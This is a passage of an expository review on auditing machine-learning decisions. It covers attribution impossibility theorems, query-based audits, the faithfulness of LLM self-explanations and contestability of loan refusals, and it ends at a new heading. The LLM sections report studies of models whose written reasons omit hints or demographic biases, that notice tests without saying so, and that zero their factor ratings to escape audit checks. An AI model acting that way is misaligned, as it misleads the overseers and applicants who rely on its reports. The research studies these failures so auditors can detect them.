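An auditor may accept a method that is usually right. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) allow for error and ask whether someone who sees only the attributions can answer a simple question about the model, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score.

Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output. Lundberg and Lee called this property local accuracy. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate contributions from each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own contribution. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a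 straight line from a reference case to the person.

Two models with a single input show how the proof works. Suppose incomes in the reference population are spread evenly between £0 and £100,000, and the applicant earns £30,000.

- Under model A, the score rises steadily from 0 at no income to 1 at £100,000.
- Under model B, the score falls steadily from 0.45 at no income to 0.25 at £40,000, then rises steadily to 0.95 at £100,000.

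Both models give the applicant a score of 0.30, and both have an average score of 0.50. Each model has only one input, so completeness requires that input's attribution to be 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 in both. But a £5,000 raise would increase her score to 0.35 under model A and lower it to 0.275 under model B.

The general proof works the same way for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution. It changes the model's outputs far from her until the average produces the required number. The argument extends to many inputs by linearity, because we can choose a model in which only income matters.

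Now suppose an auditor uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. *Sensitivity* is the probability of detecting a falling score when it does fall, and *specificity* is the probability of correctly reporting a rising one. The theorem measures both on the model for which the auditor's test does worst. Models A and B produce the same attribution, so the test must answer "falling" with the same probability for both. It follows that

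$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

An auditor who ignores the explanation and flips a coin achieves 0.5 on each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the reference population includes people outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to include models that bend as model B does. Neural networks of moderate size meet the last condition, but linear models and the lender's two-trait rule do not.

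The same argument applies to whether an input matters at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. That inference is invalid in general. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives small examples, including continuous models, in which SHAP assigns misleading scores, such as zero for an input that is relevant to the prediction.

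### Do trained models behave like the worst case?

A natural reply is that these theorems concern the worst model in a class, and training rarely produces it. A developer might well notice and remove a dip like the one in model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution. These curves are too simple for their main theorem to cover. They find that when the reference population is centred on zero and sufficiently spread out, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

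They also tested attribution methods on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the networks' actual responses with those the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment, both on the direction of an input's effect and on whether the input mattered. Simpler local methods, including LIME and plain gradients, did much better on some of the tables but not on the images. Nothing about the methods indicated in advance where they would succeed.

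These tests used only neural networks and 20 cases per dataset, so they do not establish an error rate for the tree-based models common in lending. They are still enough to require anyone who infers the direction of an effect from a SHAP value to justify that inference. The reply is stronger for LIME and gradients on tabular data.

Newer evidence also suggests that trained models can be fairly simple. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained four kinds of model on stroke patients' records, with 25 inputs each. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra query the models and write formulas to imitate them. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. For the neural networks, which were the hardest to imitate, the figure was 94.1%.

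If most deployed models are this simple, many explanations may be less misleading than the theorems allow. But GPT-6 Astra found this simplicity by querying the models, so an auditor who has only explanations cannot confirm it. In a dispute, the auditor also cannot assume the model is typical, because the bank chose it and had an interest in how its explanations would look.

### Rankings of correlated inputs

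Auditors often want to know which inputs a model relies on most, for example when they suspect that postcode is acting as a proxy for race. This is harder to determine when inputs are correlated. Günther and colleagues give an extreme case in which two inputs always have the same value. The common version of SHAP also evaluates the model on combinations where the two values differ, which never occur in practice. Someone could therefore change the SHAP values by changing the model's outputs for those combinations, without altering any real decision.

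Less extreme correlation creates a problem when an organisation retrains its model. Income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information, so a model can lean on either and predict about equally well. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such inputs can meet all of these conditions:

- **Faithful:** it places income above the debt ratio whenever the model gives income the larger attribution.
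- **Stable:** it is the same for every model that retraining could produce.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP.)

The proof assumes that retraining with different random numbers can yield one model that relies more on income and another that relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must also put income first for the second model, so it is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

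The theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike, each is equally likely to rank above the other.

Even a modest difference between the inputs' true effects can stop the rankings from reversing. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, rankings reversed in 53% of comparisons when the effects were equal and in none when they differed by about a fifth. The evidence conflicts at a correlation of 0.9, where the same difference gave a reversal rate of 48% in one of the paper's simulations and zero in another.

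Caraker and colleagues conclude that using SHAP on a single model to look for proxies of a protected trait amounts to a coin flip when the inputs are correlated and similarly important. That is too strong for an audit of one deployed model, because two auditors who compute exact SHAP values for the same model and reference population will get the same ranking of inputs. If a retrained model gives a different ranking, it may be using its inputs differently. An auditor of one deployed model can therefore accept rankings that change with retraining, though a finding about this year's model may not hold after the next update.

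A regulator assessing the lender's whole training procedure needs stability and can give up completeness instead. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions over many retrained models and reporting a tie between inputs whose order remains uncertain. In their simulations, averaging over 25 models cut reversals among correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%. The number of models needed varies widely. For one pair of measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the order still reversed in 29.8% of comparisons with 25 models, and the reversals stopped only at 50. The average also does not describe any single model, so it cannot explain why the lender refused a particular applicant.

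### Checking explanations against other people's decisions

The results so far assume that the provider computed its explanations correctly. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, drop this assumption. Their auditor could be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool their decisions and explanations but cannot query the model themselves.

A local explanation can be treated as a region around a person, together with a simple rule that should imitate the model within that region. Anchors have this form explicitly, while LIME and gradients have it implicitly, with a linear rule in a small neighbourhood. SHAP does not fit because it is unclear which region or rule its values refer to. The auditor wants to estimate how many of the explanations are bad. An explanation is bad if its rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share of the people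 in its region.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs decisions about other people it covers. In the population where half the people have each trait, the anchor "low income and short residence: refused" covers a quarter of people, so the auditor could test it on about 250 of 1,000 pooled decisions. If an anchor covers one person in 100,000, a pool of 100,000 decisions will contain about one test case.

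Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. The number of decisions an auditor needs grows roughly as $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region that any of the explanations uses. With substantially fewer decisions, every auditing procedure's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. With enough data, a simple procedure succeeds by using half of the cases to test the explanations given for the other half.

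The harder part of the proof deals with an auditor who combines weak evidence from many regions. It constructs random models for which the decisions about a few people in each region give no information about which model produced them, however many regions the auditor examines.

The region an explanation covers can become very small as the number of inputs grows. In an artificial example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to another. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either errs on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, as in the German Credit data, that share is less than one person in a billion.

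The example shows what can happen with a simple model, but real credit data do not lie on nested spheres. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg base their argument about practical methods mainly on images, where an explanation fitted to one picture is unlikely to apply to any other. They accept that an auditor can check anchors on tables with few inputs. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a later theoretical paper whose results apply to auditing anchors, supports their conclusion that very small regions require a lot of data.

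Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see greater access to the model as the only way forward. An auditor who can submit invented cases doesn't have to wait for real applicants to fall inside a region. By a standard sampling bound, about 740 random cases from the region, however small it is, are enough to estimate an explanation's error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The auditor still needs a way to generate realistic cases there.

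### Asking the model directly

An auditor with permission to query the model can also skip the explanation and test the behaviour in question. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple version of this. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in an input, and the auditor wants to know whether raising the input by up to $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. The auditor tries $n$ random changes and reports an effect if any of them moves the output far enough. This test raises no false alarms, and it detects a real effect with probability

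$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

With steepness limited to $L = 1$, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a detection probability above 90%. If ten inputs can act jointly, meeting the same standard takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The auditor also has to know $L$, since a model of unlimited steepness could have a narrow spike between the tested points. Knowing $L$ does not overcome the impossibility theorem for SHAP, which still holds for models of limited steepness.

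Auditors can need fewer queries when they aim them at a specific question. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, calculate the share of feasible changes to a single trait that would reverse a refusal. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or to none would secure approval but cutting them to one would not, so the score for loans is 2/3. The score for having a guarantor is 1 because adding one always secures approval. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it at will.

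Income and residence would each score 1 for the lender who accepts either trait and 0 for the stricter lender who demands both. SHAP gave the two traits equal negative values under either rule. Cheon and colleagues also give an example from a public credit dataset, in which a model refused an applicant and SHAP picked out four traits, including age and credit utilisation. No feasible change to any one of the four would have reversed the refusal. Changing either monthly income or the trait for multiple credit lines could have reversed it, but SHAP picked out neither.

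Auditors do not always know which question to ask. Liu and Yang tested an open-ended search by planting one flaw in each of 24 copies of their stroke models. Some copies understated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk. GPT-6 Astra was not told about the planted flaws and could only request predictions, but it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A conventional script written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24.

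The planted flaws were broad, affecting subgroups of 6–13% of patients, so the result provides little evidence about narrower faults. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to meet the test's threshold, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An auditor would have to verify each report with further queries.

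Repeated queries take a lot of work when a person has to assess every output. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the model's owner does most of this work and the auditor checks a small part of it. To establish an average, such as the share of generated test cases that meet some criterion, to within a margin $g$, the owner performs on the order of $1/g^2$ evaluations and the auditor on the order of $1/g$. For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 evaluations for the owner and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors. The protocol verifies claims about averages, so it could confirm a lender's approval rate for a group of test cases but not why the lender refused one applicant.

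## Can a language model truthfully explain its own decisions?

The explanations discussed so far come from a separate program, because most credit models output only a score or a yes or no. A large language model can also write reasons for its own decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe the growing use of such models to screen job applicants. A model may write its reasons after deciding, as a post hoc explanation, or before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought. In both cases it generates the reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they can sound right without describing what determined the decision.

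### Plausible, faithful and good reasons

Suppose a model screening applicants for a software job rejects a man and writes that he has too little experience leading a team. A recruiter would probably find this reason plausible, but it is faithful only if his lack of experience influenced the decision. The employer can check by adding three years of team leadership to his résumé and running the model again. If the model still rejects him, but offers him an interview when the employer changes only his first name to a woman's, the stated reason leaves out what decided his case.

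Whether a reason for rejecting an applicant is good depends on the job, not on whether the model acted on it. Inexperience in leading a team is a good reason if the post involves leading one, and a bad reason otherwise. The explanation "rejected because he is a man" might be faithful, but the employer would face a discrimination case. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) likewise separates explanations that accurately reflect a model's decision process from those that merely sound reasonable to people.

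### Changing one thing and asking again

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing one part of the input. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model judges the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and explains that staying late seems generous. The tester then inserts the word "secretly". If the judgement changes, a faithful explanation of the new judgement must mention the secrecy.

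| | The explanation mentions the change | The explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changes | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| The decision stays the same | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Testers do not need to know everything that influenced the model, because the inserted word is the only difference between the two inputs. However, a factor can influence the model without changing its decision, so the bottom row is less reliable than the top one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A language model can give different answers to the same input, and removing a comma can change its output, so a single changed decision may be an accident. Testers therefore need many pairs of inputs.

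### Hints in exam questions

An early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), added misleading cues, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, to reasoning problems. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that the cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions and examined the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more truthful one.

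Young repeated the design with 12 openly available models and 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Small differences between these rates mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

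By a keyword count in the same study, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a rejected applicant who receives only the final answer gets the less faithful text.

### Reasons for hiring and lending decisions

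Karvonen and Marks tested a more realistic influence than a hint in an exam question. They gave models résumés that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the name. The prompts warned the models against bias, but when the prompts also included details such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12% in favour of Black and female candidates.

The researchers searched the models' written reasoning for any mention of race or gender and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and again found no mention. The warning against bias may have contributed to this omission, since it made clear that such a reason was unacceptable, but many employers would include a similar warning.

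Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search, so that the tester does not need to guess in advance which factors matter. One language model reads a few dozen applications and proposes factors that might affect decisions. The program then creates two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and submits both to the model under test. It reports a factor if two conditions hold:

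- The decisions that change do so significantly more often in one direction than in the other.
- The model cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changes.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on one loan application after a single sentence about the applicant's religion was altered. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. These results are good evidence about the model's overall behaviour but weaker evidence about any one applicant, because the decision in a single case might have changed by chance.

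Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five of the seven favoured women without citing gender. Two models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, a bias that a tester working from a list of protected traits would probably have missed. To check their method, they instructed a model to apply certain biases and either hide or state them. The method detected 85% of the hidden biases and never reported a stated one as hidden.

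The test can still make a model look more faithful than it is, because it counts a factor as cited even when the explanation dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned demographic traits, but in loan decisions it called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a trait did affect the decision, the explanation would be false, but the test would still count the trait as disclosed.

The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning models explain their decisions more faithfully than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention influential cues significantly more often than other models do. But when Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a related non-reasoning model on loan decisions, both had the same number of biases that they did not cite.

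Some stated reasons are false. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models that had to choose between equally qualified candidates sometimes cited "better formatting" when the résumés had similar formatting. The tone of an explanation can also vary with the candidate's gender. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gave five models male and female versions of résumés with identical work histories, education and skills. The models' rationales used more adjectives of warmth and fewer of agency for the female versions. But the résumés themselves contained some gender-coded descriptions, so the models may partly have been repeating the résumés' wording.

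Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Karvonen and Marks found that written reasoning removed a racial bias in one setting, but the bias returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés from Singapore and found that asking for explanations may amplify bias. An employer that normally asks for only a yes or no, and requests reasons only when someone complains, may therefore receive an explanation of a different decision from the one the model first made.

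### What stated reasons can still reveal

An explanation can omit an important influence and still help someone predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much explanations help by having other models predict a model's decisions with and without them. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points for every model tested. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. As a probabilistic test of whether explanations are informative, this gives a more encouraging result than the worst-case theorems about attribution methods. But an explanation could help someone predict how income and debt affect decisions while concealing an effect of religion on a few applicants in every hundred.

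A model can also state a counterfactual for its own decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed changes that reversed their decisions. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested a small open model's claims that it had rejected an option because information was missing, by supplying that information. The options were possible answers to factual questions, such as which of several films had a director who died later. When the model said that it had ruled out a film because the profile omitted the director's death, the program added a sentence about the death and asked again. Adding the named fact moved the choice towards the rejected option significantly more than adding an irrelevant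 sentence did in one of three experiments, but not in the other two. About 32% of the claims that named a specific missing fact were false, because the profile already contained that fact.

### When checks depend on the explanation

Testing every factor takes many queries, so an auditor might check only the factors that the model rates as important. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, show why this rule rewards omissions. In their set-up, a model answers a question and rates the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. A factor's true influence $\Delta$ is the probability that replacing it changes the answer. The auditor estimates $\Delta$ from $n$ replacements and deducts the squared difference between the estimate and the rating. Even a truthful rating loses points on average, because the estimate varies by chance:

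$$\text{expected loss when checked} = (\text{rating} - \Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}.$$

Suppose a hiring decision depends on two factors, each with an influence of 0.5, and the auditor can check only one of them, using three replacements. When the auditor checks a factor, a truthful rating loses 0.083 on average and a rating of 0 loses 0.333. But if the auditor checks factors in proportion to their ratings, a model can avoid any check by rating both at 0.

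| How the auditor chooses what to check | Expected score for truthful ratings | Expected score for rating both factors 0 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | −0.083 | 0 |
| At random | −0.083 | −0.333 |
| At random 10% of the time, otherwise in proportion | −0.083 | −0.033 |
| At random 30% of the time, otherwise in proportion | −0.083 | −0.100 |

Under the first rule, suppressing both factors is the better choice. Random checks reverse this, because a low rating no longer reduces the chance of a check. The incentive to suppress depends on noise. If every factor's influence is exactly 0 or 1, a truthful report does as well as suppressing both factors.

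An auditor might instead offer a bonus for each checked factor that the model rated above 0. The model can then gain by inflating the ratings of factors that had no influence. A factor with $\Delta = 0$ and a rating of $r$ earns the bonus minus $r^2$, which is positive if $r$ is small enough.

Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always maximises its expected score. When factors were checked in proportion to their ratings, the agent reduced the ratings of 36.9% of all factors to zero. When checks were independent of the ratings, it was always truthful, and when 10% of the checks were reserved for random selection, it was truthful about 98% of the time. In the two-factor example, truthful ratings score higher than complete silence only if the random share exceeds $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of replacements. A 10% share would therefore be too small with three replacements,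 where the threshold is 25%, but enough with ten, where it is just over 9%.

The researchers also tested three Qwen and two DeepSeek models, using 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The score below is 1 minus the average squared error of the ratings, so a perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | Task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require several paragraphs | 0.783 |
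| BBQ | Questions designed to reveal social bias | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that require background facts | 0.458 |

A model that rated every factor 0.5 would score at least 0.75 on any benchmark, so the average ratings for BBQ and StrategyQA were worse than this uninformative answer. The BBQ score may be too low, because some of its tests swapped the identities of two people and counted any change of answer as influence, even though the correct answer could change with the swap.

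When the prompt stated the expected reward for each possible report, the five models overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional checks and truth under independent ones. Without the stated rewards, they chose the truthful report much less often. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow an explicit incentive, but gives little reason to think they work it out for themselves. An employer or bank could easily work out the incentive, so an auditor should choose some factors to test before reading the explanation.

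### Reading the model's internal activity

The tests above compare inputs with outputs. Researchers with access to the model itself can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team considers this increasingly necessary because, as models become more capable, more of their processing does not appear in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

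One way to read activations is to translate them into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The descriptions can reveal information that the model has inferred but not written, such as a user's gender or occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

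Such a description is a post hoc explanation, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithfulness. Evidence that a model represented an applicant's gender also does not show that gender affected the decision. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy methods that monitor activations.

To find out whether it did, researchers can change the activations and see whether the decisions change. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average activations for texts about different groups, which gave them a direction $u$ associated with race or gender. They then moved each activation $v$ to the neutral midpoint $b$ along that direction:

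$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u.$$

The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far the activation lies along the direction. In the four open models tested, the intervention reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only hint of race in the résumés was membership of a college's alumni network. This is evidence that these internal representations contributed to the decisions, an influence the written reasons had not mentioned. But an employer that can reach a model only through a provider's online service cannot run this test, so it must either rely on the provider or test the model itself by varying the résumés.

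## Do explanations help a person contest a decision?

An auditor wants to know how a model treats applicants in general, but a refused applicant wants a different decision in her own case. She can seek recourse, which means accepting the refusal as correct and changing something before she applies again. Or she can argue that the refusal was wrong, which depends on contestability, her ability to show the error and have the decision reversed.

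Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan with a high income. This helps her seek recourse, because she can look for a better-paid job. It helps her contest the refusal only if she already has a high income, or if the bank should not have considered income. As Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the two aims tend to need different counterfactuals. Advice about recourse has to concern traits she can change, but a challenge often concerns traits she cannot easily change, such as race or age. Recourse also assumes a cooperative context, while contesting a decision is adversarial.

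Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued that counterfactual explanations help people exercise a right to contest a decision by showing them which variables mattered. This works in simple cases. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that ten years at her address would have secured the loan, and she has lived there for twelve, she knows that the bank's record is wrong. But Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, warn that relying on the basic technical explanations now available will limit the grounds on which people can contest decisions. They think a counterfactual is unlikely to provide enough information for a challenge in court.

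### What makes a decision wrong

The evidence a challenge needs depends on what it must prove. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a lender's decisions by the lender's own aims. A lender wants to approve people who will repay, so a decision is *normatively correct* if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

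The lender cannot observe this in advance. It therefore approves people whose probability of repaying exceeds some threshold $\tau$, and accepts that some of these decisions will turn out badly. A decision is *epistemically correct* if it matches what the true probability, given the person's features $x$, would justify:

$$d(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{repays} \mid x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

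The actual decision relies on the model's estimate of that probability and on the features in the lender's records, and either can be wrong.

Suppose the threshold for approving a loan is an 80% chance of repayment. If an applicant's features imply an 85% chance but the model estimates 70%, the refusal is epistemically incorrect. If another applicant's features imply a 60% chance, refusing her is epistemically correct, even if she would have repaid.

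These definitions take the lender's values as given. An applicant could also object that an 80% threshold is too strict, or that using length of residence is unfair, but Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside. They do so partly because most disputes end in negotiation without reaching a court, and a lender cannot easily dismiss an argument based on its own standards.

They distinguish four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest.

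| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender misjudged whether she would repay | Overruling evidence that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | Her features justify a different decision | Wrong input data, or predictive multiplicity |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly for someone with features close to hers | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
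| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for someone with features close to hers | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

Only the top two levels give the lender a reason to reverse her decision. Most models are wrong about someone.

### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

Selbst and Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people can use explanations to challenge a decision by comparing them with their own intuitions. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something absurd, the model has probably made a mistake.

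Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree refused an applicant in the German Credit data who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but that it would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not turn a bad risk into a good one. If both requests deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval rather than the refusal. The tree was also a poor model, correct in 68% of test cases when 70% of applicants in the dataset were good risks, so the example does not show how often better models behave like this.

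They also build a small model for which all three kinds of explanation conflict with correct intuitions. Each applicant's score $x$ is her true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve anyone with a score of at least 0.5. The model instead estimates this probability as $2x$ for scores below 0.5 and as $2-2x$ from 0.5 upwards, so it approves applicants with scores from 0.25 to 0.75 and refuses everyone else.

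- **Counterfactual:** The model refuses an applicant at 0.20 but would approve her at 0.26. People this similar should get the same decision, and here both should be refused. The mistake is the approval at 0.26.
- **LIME:** For an applicant at 0.60, LIME reports that a higher score lowers her estimated chance of repaying. The model's estimate is indeed wrong, at 0.80 instead of 0.60. But the model approves her and everyone within 0.1 of her, and all of these approvals are correct.
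- **Anchor:** For an applicant at 0.55, the anchor is "between 0.25 and 0.75: approved". This conflicts with the correct rule that people below 0.5 should be refused. The model is wrong about someone at 0.49 but right about her.

The anchor example works because the correct rule does not cover the applicant. If it did, the decision about her would be wrong, but she could show this from the rule and the decision, without an anchor.

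An explanation that conflicts with a person's intuition gives them grounds to contest a decision only if the intuition is right. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take on the debt. A very high income may come from volatile self-employment and so make repayment less likely.

A strange explanation may still be enough to get a case reviewed. Huang and Grote distinguish a *triggering* standard, which requires evidence of a serious possibility of error, from an *overturn* standard, which requires evidence that justifies reversing the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard, so their more favourable view of counterfactual explanations is largely compatible with the negative results of Freiesleben and colleagues.

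Discrimination is an important exception, because the applicant does not have to prove that she would repay. Huang and Grote argue that the counterfactual "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to support a challenge, even if a smaller change to some other trait would also have reversed the decision. Other cases require more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skill service jobs that used personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would also need to connect his score to his condition and show that the condition was irrelevant to the work.

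Ruling out discrimination takes many counterfactuals. A model might still reject an applicant if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five yes-or-no traits that an employer must not consider, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they consider sufficient for reversal.

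**Predictive multiplicity.** Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices that the data and its knowledge of lending leave open, such as the random seed. For one applicant, 30 models approve and 70 refuse. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. At least 30% are wrong in either case, so the estimated lower bound on the chance of error is 0.3. In general,

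$$P(\text{error}) \ge \min\{P(\text{approve}),\, P(\text{refuse})\}.$$

The bound rests on three assumptions:

- The deployed model is a random draw from the same selection process as the others.
- The applicant's recorded features are correct.
- The bank has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others.

The estimate also comes from a sample of models, and on average it is slightly too low.

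This probability describes the process of choosing a model. It does not mean that the applicant's refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. If she should be refused, the 30 models that approved her are wrong and the bank's model is right, and the split between the models cannot show whether this is the case. The split gives her a strong argument that an arbitrary choice by the bank could have changed the outcome, but a weaker argument that the bank should now approve her. It therefore seems more useful for getting the refusal reviewed than for deciding the result of the review.

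The choice of models also has to be fair. Freiesleben and colleagues propose sampling them at random and without reference to the applicant's features, which would stop a bank from picking models because they give the same decision as its own.

An applicant may be able to contest a bank's decision because the input data were wrong. For example, the bank may have an old employment status on file, or a court record that belongs to someone with the same name. If the applicant proves the correct values and the model produces a different decision with them, the original decision was incorrect because it relied on false information. This argument assumes that the model itself is right, but the bank could deny that only by questioning the model it uses to make decisions.

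A person can contest a decision with overruling evidence, which is important information missing from otherwise correct data. A student accused of cheating can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes that the detection software did not use, and a loan applicant might show a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that a decision should take account of all available evidence. They offer a proof that considering more features cannot increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided that the predictions are as good as the features allow.

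This holds in general for the number of errors only when the threshold is 50%. Suppose the threshold is 80% and a group of applicants has an 85% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all and is wrong about 15% of them. New evidence then divides them into two equal groups with chances of 95% and 75%. The lender now refuses the second group, and the overall error rate rises to 40%, because most of the people it refuses would have repaid. An 80% threshold implies that a default costs the lender four times as much as missing a good borrower, so the extra evidence still helps the lender, but it does not always help applicants.

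Overruling evidence is also hard to use because the bank usually has no model that includes the new information. The applicant has to negotiate with the bank and explain why the contract makes repayment likely enough.

### Letting people test the model themselves

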